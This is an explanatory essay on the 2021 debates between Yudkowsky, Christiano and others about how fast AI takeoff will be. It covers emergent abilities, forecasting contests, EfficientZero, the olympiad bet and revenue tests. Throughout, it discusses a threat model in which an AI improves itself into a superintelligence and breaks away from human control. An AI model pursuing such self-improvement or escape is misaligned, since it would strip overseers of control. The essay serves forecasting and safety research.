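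This explains many of the examples, but probably not all. Wei and colleagues had pointed out that some jumps occur on multiple-choice tests, where the model gives only one answer. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of text. Models with the same loss did equally well on 12 tests, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which covered school and professional exams and mathematical word problems, models guessed until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. For the two sets of exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability the model gave to the right answer, a continuous measure, and the threshold remained. A forecaster who saw only models with loss above the threshold, and extended their flat line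 of scores, would have predicted no progress. Once loss fell below the threshold, scores did rise, but gradually.

Chance differences between training runs can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares small models that differ only in their random starting point. On addition problems longer than those in training, their results fall into separate clusters instead of spreading evenly, even on a continuous measure. Laboratories usually train only one model of each large size, so a graph of their results could show a sudden jump even if the chance of success had been rising smoothly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes several continuous measures changing together at one point in training. Both results come from small models, so they are weak evidence about the largest ones.

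Another explanation is that the seemingly separate abilities all came from the same few sources. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes research by Lu and colleagues that attributes them to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and the ability to learn from examples in the prompt. That would explain why so many abilities seemed to arrive together with GPT-3, and it resembles Yudkowsky's idea that one general skill can open up many fields. But *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes the growth of the ability to learn from prompts as predictable, in which case Christiano could have forecast it from smaller models if he had known to measure it.

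### The MATH forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks. Forecasters had to predict the best result that any model would achieve on each benchmark by 30 June 2022. The hardest benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them, and one doctoral student solved about 75%.

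| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

*Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), an invited talk by Steinhardt, described progress on MATH as much faster than predicted. Forecasters had expected models to reach 52% only in 2025, and even that forecast had surprised Steinhardt, who thought it too optimistic. A second group, which he had chosen for its good track record and interest in AI, had considered 50% fairly high even for 2026. But the forecasters had overestimated how well models would resist being fooled by altered images.

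These results clearly show that people underestimated the pace of progress. They are weaker evidence on whether progress was continuous. Nearly all the gain on MATH came from one Google model, Minerva, which appeared on the last day of the contest, so the record rose from 7% to 50% at once. But MATH was only a year old and had no long trend to break, and Minerva was about three years ahead of the forecast, not ten. Google had also trained it on a large amount of mathematical text, which earlier attempts had lacked. Scores on a new benchmark often improve quickly once a well-funded team tries it, as Christiano would expect.

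The leap from 7% to 50% looks less extreme when measured by individual steps. If a typical problem takes ten steps, a model that solves 7% of problems gets about 77% of steps right, and one that solves 50% gets about 93% right. A forecaster who expected that improvement in steps would have predicted the result, but the contest's forecasters had only the final scores to extrapolate from.

After that, forecasts improved. *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt's review of the second year, compares predictions he had published in July 2022 with results from June 2023. The best score on MATH had reached 69.6%, slightly below the middle of his range. He had correctly named most of the sources of improvement but left out an important one, the use of more data to train larger models. Participants in a separate tournament did worse before they knew about Minerva. The tournament's superforecasters,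 people with excellent records on other subjects, at first gave only a 5% chance that any model would exceed 55% on MATH by 2024.

### What newer models add

In September 2024 OpenAI's o1 solved about 95% of MATH, whereas the 2021 forecasts had pointed to about 80% in 2028. Unlike GPT-3, o1 works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and it performs better with more computing power for that reasoning. Developers of the 2025 and 2026 models have relied heavily on the same approach. The 2020 curves describe only how loss falls during training on text, so they no longer cover all the ways more computing power can improve a model.

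These models also attempt much longer tasks. Researchers now measure a model's "time horizon", which is how long a software task takes a human if the model completes such tasks half the time. If each step succeeds with probability p, the model completes half of all tasks that have ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%, so cutting the error rate tenfold makes the tasks about ten times longer. Unlike the loss, the time horizon is close to something employers pay for, so it partly answers Gwern's complaint that smooth curves describe nothing useful. The pace of progress is still hard to forecast. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecast of the time horizon for 2026, made in mid-January, already looked clearly too low by early March.

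Forecasters can also combine many benchmarks into one index. At the start of 2026 the best model scored 154 on one such index, and the top score had recently been rising by 15.5 points a year. A forecaster could extend that trend to estimate the likely score on each test. Milestones outside the tests were harder to predict. The January forecasts on Planned Obsolescence also included a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. By the summer AI had proved dozens of specialised theorems, and the forecaster at first counted the prediction as wrong, but after checking found it hard to say whether it was.

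## What did the researchers disagree about in the 2021 conversations?

By September 2021, GPT-3 was more than a year old and both camps thought it supported their view. That month they began debating in text chats on Discord, a messaging service. MIRI published the logs from November onwards and deliberately left them raw, with timestamps and many of the misunderstandings. Bensinger posted them in *2021 MIRI Conversations*, roughly in the order they took place. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists the main participants as Yudkowsky of MIRI, Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Richard Ngo, who had recently moved to OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, and Christiano, who had left OpenAI and now ran the Alignment Research Center. Nate Soares of MIRI and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, joined some of the discussions.

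Eight of the twelve conversations dealt at least partly with takeoff. The other four were mainly about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend.

| Date in 2021 | Main participants | What they discussed about takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Whether the theory of self-improvement fits real AI |
| 14–15 September | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Christiano's 2018 post |
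| 18–20 September | Tallinn, Soares, Yudkowsky | The point at which an AI's improvement runs away |
| 20–21 September | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | Go, past technologies and the evolution of brains |
| 21–22 September | Shulman, Yudkowsky | AI in the economy, scaling laws |
| 22–24 September | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | Whether early prototypes have little effect |
| 23 September–2 October | Most of the group | How to forecast technology |
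| 19 October–27 November | Christiano, Yudkowsky | EfficientZero, human evolution |

### Ngo's objection to the theory of self-improvement

Ngo told Yudkowsky that his early work relied too much on one powerful abstraction, optimisation applied to itself, and paid too little attention to how messy such ideas become in the real world. Ngo also thought Christiano had made a strong case that AI would progress a great deal before self-improvement drove a takeoff. Yudkowsky could not remember Christiano's arguments changing his mind at all, but said AlphaZero and the success of deep learning had changed it a lot.

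Yudkowsky admitted a mistake but described it differently. In 2008 he had concentrated on what happens once an AI can redesign itself, and had overlooked the possibility that people would get powerful systems earlier by running ordinary training on 10,000 chips. His mistake was like that of a company that worries about how its app will cope with a million users, then fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app. The company's ideas about a million users may have been correct, but it never got that far. He partly blamed the debate with Hanson, because he had put his effort into overcoming Hanson's objections and persuading the audience, and had not asked how else Hanson might turn out to be wrong.

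Ngo replied that a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes incorrect if it depends on the assumption that nothing else will matter more. Yudkowsky agreed, and said people should learn to state such assumptions. He added that he had always offered self-improvement as an account of how AGI gets far beyond people, not of how AI reaches the human level. Nothing between 2008 and 2021 refuted this narrower claim, but it covers only the last part of a takeoff, and Christiano was mostly disputing the earlier part.

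### An industry or a prototype

Much of what Christiano and Yudkowsky wrote in September clarified what each of them believed, but they still disagreed about where the decisive system would come from.

Christiano expected a world-ending AI system to come from within a vast industry. He thought earlier systems would already have done the same things nearly as well, and companies would be earning money from them and investing accordingly. He estimated that the world was spending around $10 billion a year on AI research in 2021, plus another $100 billion on hardware research, and expected the total to reach trillions. He also thought that if a world-ending system could appear without close predecessors, products earning $100 billion a year should sometimes appear that way too.

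Yudkowsky thought AGI could just as well come from a prototype outside the main areas of investment. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, companies were investing billions in better software, but no other team of about fifteen people with access to a large company's chips was trying to build anything like it. Similarly, the world might spend a trillion dollars on AI while hardly anyone worked on the part that led to AGI. This would be what Peter Thiel calls a "secret". Thiel believes innovation has slowed in rich countries partly because people stopped believing in secrets and so stopped looking for them.

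Yudkowsky accepted that the path might run through work that had already made investors rich, or even through the area then drawing the most investment, although he thought the latter fit the history he knew less well. He objected to treating the crowded path as the default. That would require AI research to become very different from what it was in 2021, and he wanted to know how Christiano could be confident that it would. Christiano answered a week later that the change was well under way. Deep learning already seemed to him like a typical industry scaling up. New ideas increasingly brought gains that a developer could also get from a modestly larger model, and fewer of them were surprising.

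Christiano's view also depends on AI earning large sums before it becomes dangerous, and Yudkowsky doubted that regulators would allow this. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman went through the American economy by sector and found trillions of dollars in manufacturing, over a trillion in finance, nearly half a trillion in software and hundreds of billions in warehouses and logistics, most of it in areas where the law already permitted automation. He added that even in medicine, a licensed doctor could pass on a machine's advice. Yudkowsky objected that this list of hopeful factors didn't account for how much would go wrong. He thought the same reasoning would have wrongly predicted, in early 2020, that some country would rush to build vaccine factories and sell the doses before American approval. Shulman answered that past growth figures already reflect a normal amount of folly,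 so forecasts that extend them do too. That is a good answer for ordinary growth, but a weaker one if governments react to powerful AI in ways they never have before.

### When does money close the gap?

The disagreement depends on how many teams are on the right path, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that each of n teams will find a crucial idea at a random time in a ten-year period. The average gap between the first discovery and the second is 10/(n + 1) years. On average, the leader is ahead by more than three years with two teams, about six months with twenty, and about eighteen days with 200. Only teams on the right path count, so a trillion-dollar industry with two such teams gives no more protection against a long lead than a tiny industry with two. How much advantage the lead gives depends on the speed of takeoff.

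Money also buys hardware, which can make up for a lack of ideas. Christiano guessed that a year of progress in software was worth about as much as doubling the hardware. By that estimate, a team with a thousandth of its rival's computing power would have to be ten years ahead in software to match it, because 2^10 is roughly 1,000. Yudkowsky had guessed that doubling the hardware would bring AI forward by only about three months, which cuts the necessary lead to two and a half years. He also expected software to matter more as AGI approached. By either estimate, a small team needs a much bigger discovery than a large one.

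Small teams do sometimes beat large companies. Yudkowsky said he could not see how Christiano's view allowed for the software industry of 1980 to 2000, when start-ups often made better products than Microsoft. A reader of the discussion with Shulman gave the example of DeepL, a translation company with far fewer researchers and much less computing power than Google. The reader thought DeepL was better than Google Translate. Academic comparisons of the two gave conflicting results, and another reader doubted that Google had much reason to improve a service that brought in little money. Christiano had already told Yudkowsky that ten competent people might well outperform Google Translate, and that he would need to know how much money was involved before deciding how surprised to be. DeepL is evidence that a small team can match a large company that isn't trying very hard, but it never got far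 ahead of Google.

Yudkowsky had another reason to think investors would back the wrong technology. He imagined someone investing in animals over the course of evolution, looking for the fastest runners. That investor would choose cheetahs and ignore early humans, because intelligence doesn't help an animal outpace a cheetah until it is enough to build a car, and by then the contest is almost decided. Similarly, companies might invest heavily in factory robots while the research leading to AGI produced nothing to sell.

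Christiano replied that the comparison used the wrong job. He cared more about when an AGI could help people design robots, and especially AI, than about when it could run a better robot. The cheetah story has no equivalent to this, since early humans could not help improve the process of evolution. He thought that even mediocre help with research would be valuable enough to attract enormous investment. Yudkowsky said that AI replacing human designers sounded to him like a world that was about to end or had already ended. Companies have since paid heavily for AI that only assists human programmers and researchers, which supports Christiano's view on this point.

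### EfficientZero

On 3 November 2021 Yudkowsky raised a new result that, if true, seemed to him to be "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view. EfficientZero, a program from outside DeepMind, had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. DeepMind had trained MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, on 200 million frames, 2,000 times as many. Yudkowsky noted at once, though, that MuZero seemed to play better.

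Estimates of the gap soon shrank. Shah pointed out that, given the same two hours of play, EfficientZero scored only about 2.7 or 2.8 times as high as the previous best program. Yudkowsky answered that scores were the wrong measure and asked how many frames the older program would need to catch up. He wrote to the paper's first author, who said the team had lacked the time and computers to test this systematically. Gwern Branwen estimated that a version of MuZero that learns repeatedly from old frames would need about four times as many frames as EfficientZero.

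Christiano thought efficiency on this test might have risen fourfold in one year, twofold in the next and fourfold again with EfficientZero. On those estimates, it rose 32-fold in three years, or slightly more than threefold a year, so EfficientZero represented a little over a year of progress. At the same pace, a tenfold jump would have equaled two years of progress. Even a 2,000-fold jump would have equaled between six and seven years, which is below the ten that AI Impacts required for a discontinuity.

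EfficientZero's method was also fairly easy to explain. It combined MuZero's way of searching ahead with a richer kind of prediction used by SPR, a program from a smaller academic group that had held the record. MuZero learns how a game works from signals such as the score, which carry little information about each frame. SPR also learns to predict its own internal description of the next frame, which consists of hundreds of numbers or more. Christiano said that simply combining the earlier methods would have been enough to beat the record, and that academics had probably not done so because MuZero was hard to rebuild.

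But if the idea was that obvious, DeepMind should have had it first. Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, said people had been talking about it since around 2018. Ngo expected Yudkowsky to object that DeepMind saw both Atari and learning from less data as steps towards AGI, so its neglect of this combination counted against the theory that people aiming at AGI keep progress smooth. Yudkowsky argued that if two years of neglect could explain a jump here, the research that eventually produces AGI might also have been neglected for two years.

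Christiano replied that learning an Atari game in two hours had almost no economic value, and that DeepMind probably did not care much about it. He ranked fields from least to most crowded, starting with EfficientZero's, followed by language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021 and computer vision in 2021. He expected the field behind anything close to transformative AI to be far more crowded than any of these, and agreed that his view depended on this. He said that a single big application from a clever idea in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view if the stakes were within a few orders of magnitude of those of transformative AI.

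DeepMind published similar results almost immediately. Barnes also heard from a friend there that researchers had tried the idea earlier, when they were not concerned with saving data, and had seen no benefit. Holden Karnofsky asked why the argument had not paused once the estimated gain fell to fourfold. Yudkowsky agreed that it should have, since a fourfold gain over two years was the normal speed of software progress. Later in November he told Christiano, "you win a Bayes point".

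Christiano deserves credit here because he had doubted both the size of the jump and DeepMind's interest in the test before the facts were known. The episode is weaker evidence about AGI. Both men thought that a neglected field could see a jump, but they disagreed about whether the field that produces AGI will be neglected.

### Is there a core of general ability?

Yudkowsky thought the prototype would be dangerous, and not just sudden, because he believed general intelligence has a core, a set of parts that do little separately but start to work once enough of them are together. He compared adding one of these parts to adding a gear to a machine, as opposed to turning up a dial by 50%. In the story he was drafting that November, Google publishes a technique that looks like a 20% improvement but lets a separate project keep learning from experience, which that project could not do at all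 before. Christiano did not think GPT-3 was missing a core of this kind. It often failed to understand what was going on, but he expected this problem to fade as models grew and developers made modest changes to them.

Tallinn compared Yudkowsky's view to a pit that any system near the edge would inevitably fall into. Yudkowsky was very confident that an AI well above John von Neumann's level would improve itself into a superintelligence. He was much less sure about the approach to the edge, which he called a slide, where ability might rise quickly just because developers added computing power. Tallinn thought the edge could only be so sharp, since human genes had apparently ended up right beside it.

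Cotra stated the difference most clearly, by asking how long an AI would need to go through an intelligence explosion without human help. Weak systems could never do it. Yudkowsky expected that as systems improved, the time would drop straight from never to a fairly short period. Christiano expected it to drop to a very long period first and then keep falling, and his natural guess was that it would halve every year.

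Both agreed that an AI needing two years would come before one needing two hours. Getting from two years to two hours takes about thirteen halvings. If each halving takes a year, the slower AI appears thirteen years earlier and finishes long before the faster one exists. For the faster AI to arrive within the slower one's two years, the time needed would have to halve about every eight weeks. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires either progress at that rate or a first working system that is already fast, which a core would provide if one exists.

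His best evidence for a core was evolution. He argued that if intelligence depended mainly on brain size, dinosaurs or elephants should have developed it first, because a larger brain would have used a smaller share of such big animals' energy. He concluded that the ancestors of humans must have had better algorithms. Christiano thought the number of neurons explained most of the difference between chimpanzees and people.

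Shulman supplied figures that weaken the argument from large animals. In rodents, brain mass rises with the number of neurons to the power of 1.6, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is about forty times as heavy. In primates the power is about 1.1, so the brain is only about thirteen times as heavy. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but 98% of them are in the cerebellum, which largely handles fine control of movement. The human cerebral cortex has three times as many neurons as the elephant's, in half the mass. Some of the advantage that Yudkowsky credited to algorithms may therefore have come from better hardware. Shulman leaned towards size, experience and motivation as the main explanation, but he said the biological evidence did not clearly establish it.

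By then Cotra understood Yudkowsky to be saying that the important innovation came somewhere between dinosaurs and primates, and that larger brains became worthwhile afterwards. She asked why AI's equivalent should still lie ahead, when it might have been the neural network itself or backpropagation, the method developers use to train one. If so, further progress would come mostly from scaling, as Christiano expected. A reader answered for Yudkowsky that primate brains still did not scale very well, so evolution probably found further innovations on the way to humans, and one of these was the core. Yudkowsky had said something close to this the day before, but he held it less firmly than his claim about dinosaurs. His strongest evidence from evolution is therefore evidence for an innovation that AI may already have had.

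### Why they had no common measure

Christiano wanted to settle the dispute with numbers and offered to use almost any measure. Yudkowsky distrusted each one, largely because he expected people to switch between measures of AI progress when it suited them. He said that home computers became much faster between 1990 and 2000 but not between 2010 and 2020, yet people kept Moore's law looking steady by changing what they plotted. In AI, a "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text, so a company can build one with trillions of parameters quite cheaply. People could then cite the parameter count if the model did well, or say they had meant the number of training operations if it disappointed.

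Shulman responded to that example by pointing out that the experiments behind the scaling laws kept the network's design fixed, so they never implied that a different and cheaper design would do as well. He added that people's impressions of how much sense a model made rose along with its benchmark scores. Yudkowsky still thought the two could stop rising together somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

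They then tried counting innovations. Yudkowsky had predicted that a model able to pass for a smart person would need at least one major change of architecture, so Christiano listed possible changes and asked which were major. Yudkowsky called layers that solve optimisation problems a big change, and weights shared across layers a small one. He was tempted to call mixture of experts small too, despite its very different structure, because he thought the model would still be doing the same thing. Christiano concluded that by these standards AI already had more than one big change a year. Yudkowsky answered that big changes are easy to try and rarely bring big improvements. The prediction no longer separated their views, because Yudkowsky was judging a change by whether it let a model do a new kind of thing, and neither of them could plot that.

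Shulman suggested that a sudden fall in AI systems' error on programming or university competition mathematics might distinguish the two views. He would believe Yudkowsky's view if one local discovery, with a much bigger effect than the transformer, caused the fall. Yudkowsky agreed that this was much more likely on his view than on Christiano's, but he did not think it would take anything much bigger than the transformer, and he did not predict it for the next three years.

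### What they agreed on

Cotra asked why GPT-3's success did not count in Christiano's favor, since he and Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's research before founding Anthropic, had expected it to work. Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3 was "noticeable evidence" for their view, because they had predicted its performance more narrowly than he had. He warned that people who bet on a trend collect small wins until it breaks, and then lose more than they gained. Shulman did not disagree. Because scaling laws had held over eight or nine orders of magnitude, he was fairly confident they would hold for the next couple, but not for the next ten.

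The two sides were also close on the final stage. Shulman expected an intelligence explosion within a year of broadly human-level AGI, and Yudkowsky could imagine up to two years in which strange, half-brilliant systems existed without changing much. Shah concluded that the two sides agreed about almost everything until, on Yudkowsky's view, the core that drives AI's impact goes from absent to present. If so, they could not make a bet that would be settled in time to be useful. A reader thought this went slightly too far, since Yudkowsky expected a core partly because he believed sudden advances are common in technology generally, which implies that more observable trends would break along the way.

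## Which predictions could be bet on, and how did they turn out?

Shah had concluded that the two sides agreed too much about the near future to make a useful bet on it. He was nearly right, since Christiano and Yudkowsky made only one formal bet, about a mathematics competition. They also made several forecasts in passing, mostly about money, and by late 2026 some of these had clearly come true or failed.

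### Why bets were hard to find

Yudkowsky's most distinctive prediction was that an AI system would break away from the rest of the world while the economy still looked normal. Until that happens, a world heading for a fast takeoff can look much like one heading for a slow takeoff. When Yudkowsky and Christiano considered betting on whether the world economy would grow by 10% in one year, Christiano told him, "you don't get to win until doom". Money would also be of little use to someone who expects to win only as the world ends, so they talked mostly about credit for good forecasting.

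Christiano later illustrated this with two people who disagree about when the world will end. Suppose one is certain that it will end in exactly ten years, and the other thinks it is equally likely to end at any moment before then. If five years pass and the world hasn't ended, the second person's theory becomes half as likely relative to the first. Only the world ending during those five years could have moved the odds toward the second theory.

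Bets were also hard to find because Yudkowsky and Christiano each thought their view fitted the present well, and both forecast the near future by extending trends. Cotra suggested choosing a basket of AI performance measures and betting on how many would rise faster than expected within two or three years. Yudkowsky liked the idea in principle but expected disputes over what counted as a break in a trend. He also thought a trend measured by a benchmark was more likely to continue, because developers would aim at the benchmark.

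Christiano had offered to bet on almost anything because he was tired of hearing that reality kept surprising people who reasoned as he did. He argued, it seems correctly, that neither he nor Yudkowsky could claim the better record if their methods gave the same forecasts until the final stage.

In a later exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky tried working backwards from the end. He said that spending more than $50 billion on one model would feel slightly more like Christiano's world than his own, and that spending $10 trillion would feel much more like it, as would ordinary, fairly good programmers earning $20 million a year. Christiano didn't expect many programmers ever to earn even $10 million, and thought the main dangers from AI would come before anyone spent $10 trillion on a model. One of Christiano's own warning signs was an AI that could fully replace programmers while total investment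 in improving it stayed small. That has not happened, since companies now invest heavily in AI for programming.

### The olympiad bet

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky found a clearer disagreement, over when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Contestants have nine hours over two days to write proofs for six problems. Christiano (2022) set out the terms the following February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The question was whether an "AI made before the IMO is able to get a gold", under the normal time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8%. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16% because Yudkowsky did not raise it.

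Christiano had been more confident that machines would fail at the hardest problems. But he raised his estimate for gold because a contestant can sometimes win it by solving only four of the six problems, and some problems that are hard for people can be solved by mechanical methods. An AI would also have four annual papers, and one of them might happen to suit it. He put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth, at only 4%. Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

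They scored the bet in bits, with one bit for each factor of two between their probabilities for the outcome. Yudkowsky gave a gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so a yes would earn Yudkowsky log₂(16/8) = 1 bit. A no would earn Christiano only log₂(92/84), or about 0.13 bits, because both men already expected it. Christiano would need seven or eight such wins to make up for one loss. By his own probabilities, each man could still expect a small gain, about 0.04 bits for Christiano and 0.05 for Yudkowsky.

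Taken literally, one bit of evidence means that someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano if the answer was yes. A reader thought this was far too strong for a question that neither man had studied for long, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano agreed that hardly changing one's mind would be reasonable.

Manifold users could bet play money on the same question in the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. It would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. In 2024, specialised systems from Google DeepMind scored 28 points, one short of gold, although they took longer than the rules allow. Christiano had said in advance that silver would not count. At one point before the 2025 contest, the market price implied a 45% chance of gold by the end of that year.

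In July 2025 experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold. The olympiad's graders marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI asked three former medallists to mark its answers. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won, and the market resolved to yes. Neither model solved the sixth problem, so the outcome to which Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen.

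Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the medals revealed little about what AI could newly do. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, had rated the five problems the models solved between 5 and 25, or easy to medium, and the sixth a "brutal" 50. Only one other IMO exam since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or lower. AI had already solved harder problems, including one rated 30 from the American olympiad and one rated 40 from the 2024 IMO. Epoch AI thought the real advance was in reliability, since each model wrote five complete proofs without a logical gap and had only one attempt at each problem.

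Luck therefore helped Yudkowsky. On a paper with the usual two hard problems, the same models might have won silver. But Christiano had allowed for a lucky paper when he chose 8%, so the luck does not excuse his forecast.

The result shows that Christiano underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics, but it is weak evidence of a jump, because the best score had risen by only seven points in a year. Christiano had warned that the bet would not test whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extend. But he also wrote that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, since it would suggest that engineering effort mattered more than smooth scaling. That change multiplies the odds by 2.3, slightly more than the bet's own score would.

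### Coding assistants and Nvidia

Christiano used OpenAI's Codex as an example of what he meant by smooth growth. He thought its value might quickly reach "some starting point <$10M/year" and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if within two years it leapt ahead and programmers everywhere adopted it.

Christiano and Yudkowsky considered a bet in which Christiano would win if income grew as a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky would win if it was "jumpier", but they couldn't agree on how to measure this. Steady technical progress can still produce uneven income, because companies choose when to release products. Competition can also keep a company's income well below the value of what it sells.

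Christiano's figure was far too low, even if he meant it only as an illustration. If coding assistants had earned $10 million in 2022 and doubled their income every year, they would have earned $80 million in 2025. By November 2025, six months after its general release, Anthropic's Claude Code alone was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, and it had several large competitors. To grow from $10 million to $1 billion in three years, income must more than quadruple each year.

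He did better on continuity. Early coding assistants completed lines of code, later ones wrote whole functions, and their successors took on complete tasks. People found each generation useful enough to pay for, as he had expected. Customers could already buy weaker products of the same kind before one product reached a billion dollars in six months, although that growth does look like a jump in income.

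Christiano's forecast about Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, was wrong. He believed its lead let it charge about ten times what its chips cost to make, and that competitors would soon reduce this margin. He predicted "a relative fall in nvidia compared to other AI-exposed companies", and named TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, as a possible comparison. He had made the same investment the year before and lost, because his other semiconductor shares rose 50% while Nvidia's rose 70%, but he said he liked the bet even more for the following year.

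By September 2023 Nvidia's share price had roughly doubled and TSMC's had fallen. In October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. Its gross margin rose from about 65% of sales in the 2022 financial year to about 75% in 2025, so it went from charging just under three times its production costs to charging four times.

Yudkowsky had made no counter-prediction, so he earns no credit for this, but he had asked a good question. He asked how Nvidia kept such a lead when so much money was at stake, which did not sound to him like the world Christiano described. Christiano answered that the lead had not been worth much, as Nvidia had sold few chips for anything except games. The lead then became extremely valuable and still lasted for years, which counts against Christiano's expectation that large investments quickly erode an advantage. It is not evidence that technology advances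 in jumps, since a company can keep a lead while everyone improves steadily.

### What was "pretty darn prohibited"?

Yudkowsky came closest to ruling something out when Christiano described the last years before takeoff. Christiano imagined investors putting trillions of dollars into AI research, mainly in the hope of future profits, and thought revenue would probably be in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He expected regulation to prevent AI from earning money on that scale, except perhaps in some unusual business that governments failed to control.

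He did not say the same about smaller sums. He could imagine, for example, an AI companion industry worth a hundred billion dollars within ten years. He also named coding as a relatively unregulated business where income might jump. Christiano thought AI could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year simply by attracting money that technology companies already spent on research.

The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. That is a tenth of a trillion dollars, so events have not yet contradicted Yudkowsky. Investment is closer to the level he doubted. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. Regulation has clearly not kept AI revenue small, but Yudkowsky did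 not expect programming and office work to face the strictest rules.

### Growth of 10% and the Riemann hypothesis

Christiano forecast that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude growth that was a rebound from a pandemic. They set no deadline, and world growth is still around 3%, so neither man has won.

In 2022 Christiano proposed a similar bet with a deadline. He gave a probability above 25% that the world would have four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Four years at exactly 10% would raise output by 46%, so this condition was easier to meet than his four-year doubling. He suggested that Yudkowsky could win early if, for example, output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before, since there might not be time for four years of fast growth. He admitted that such conditions were somewhat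 arbitrary.

In September 2021 Yudkowsky suggested that a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis before any large acceleration in economic growth would fit his view better than Christiano's. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that AI would prove the hypothesis before world economic growth reached a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky did not expect growth to reach that rate at all. He put the chance of a machine proof before the end of the world at roughly 40% if the end came within about five years and 65% if it took longer.

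AI proved the hypothesis in November 2026, just over five years later, while growth was nowhere near 7%. If Yudkowsky's two figures are treated as forecasts of the same event, the lower one gains him log₂(0.40/0.33), or about 0.3 bits, and the higher one gains him nearly a full bit.

Both men had given reasons not to treat such a result as strong evidence. Yudkowsky worried that current methods might suit this problem and still be far from AGI. Christiano said that a proof would not surprise him much, because formal mathematics resembled board games in some ways and he expected 7% economic growth to come late in the process. Still, AI has now solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics without visibly affecting world economic growth. This is a little easier to explain on Yudkowsky's view.

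### Christiano's revenue test

In 2023 Christiano proposed using AI revenue as evidence about takeoff. He expected general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive. People who expect a fast takeoff think it will begin when AI earns less, but seldom say how much less. Christiano assumed on their behalf that takeoff was equally likely to begin in any tenfold range between $10 million and $10 trillion a year.

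This range spans six tenfold increases, and a revenue of $1 billion is two of them above the bottom. If Christiano's assumption is right, someone who expects a fast takeoff should have given a four-in-six chance of revenue getting that far without one, while someone who expects a slow takeoff should have been almost certain of it. Reaching $1 billion without a fast takeoff therefore multiplies the odds in favour of slow takeoff by 3/2.

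| Annual AI revenue without a takeoff | Chance of getting this far if takeoff is fast | Odds of slow takeoff multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 4/6 | 1.5 |
| $10 billion | 3/6 | 2 |
| $100 billion | 2/6 | 3 |
| $1 trillion | 1/6 | 6 |

Christiano guessed that revenue would be about $1 billion in 2023 and reach $10 billion within two or three years, if not faster. By Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic alone have passed $100 billion, so the multiplier on the odds of a slow takeoff is now at least 3, or about 1.6 bits. A multiplier of 3 would lower a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff to one in seven, and a 90% chance to 75%.

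The multiplier depends on the range. Christiano was willing to raise the upper limit to $100 trillion, which lowers the multiplier at $100 billion from 3 to about 2.3. An AI safety researcher in the same discussion argued that people had long known AI could do at least a billion dollars' worth of ordinary work, since translation was already an industry worth about $60 billion a year. Starting the range at $1 billion makes the multiplier 2.

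The researcher's main objection was that a belief in fast takeoff implies nothing about this revenue, just as the law of conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium, and nobody thinks less of the law for that. If language models are not an early form of AGI, their revenue depends on their abilities and the size of their markets, and it does not show how AGI will behave once someone builds it. Another participant said that someone might divide mental work into a weak kind and a strong kind that leads to general intelligence. That person would change their mind only if they saw AI do the strong kind, however much the weak kind earned.

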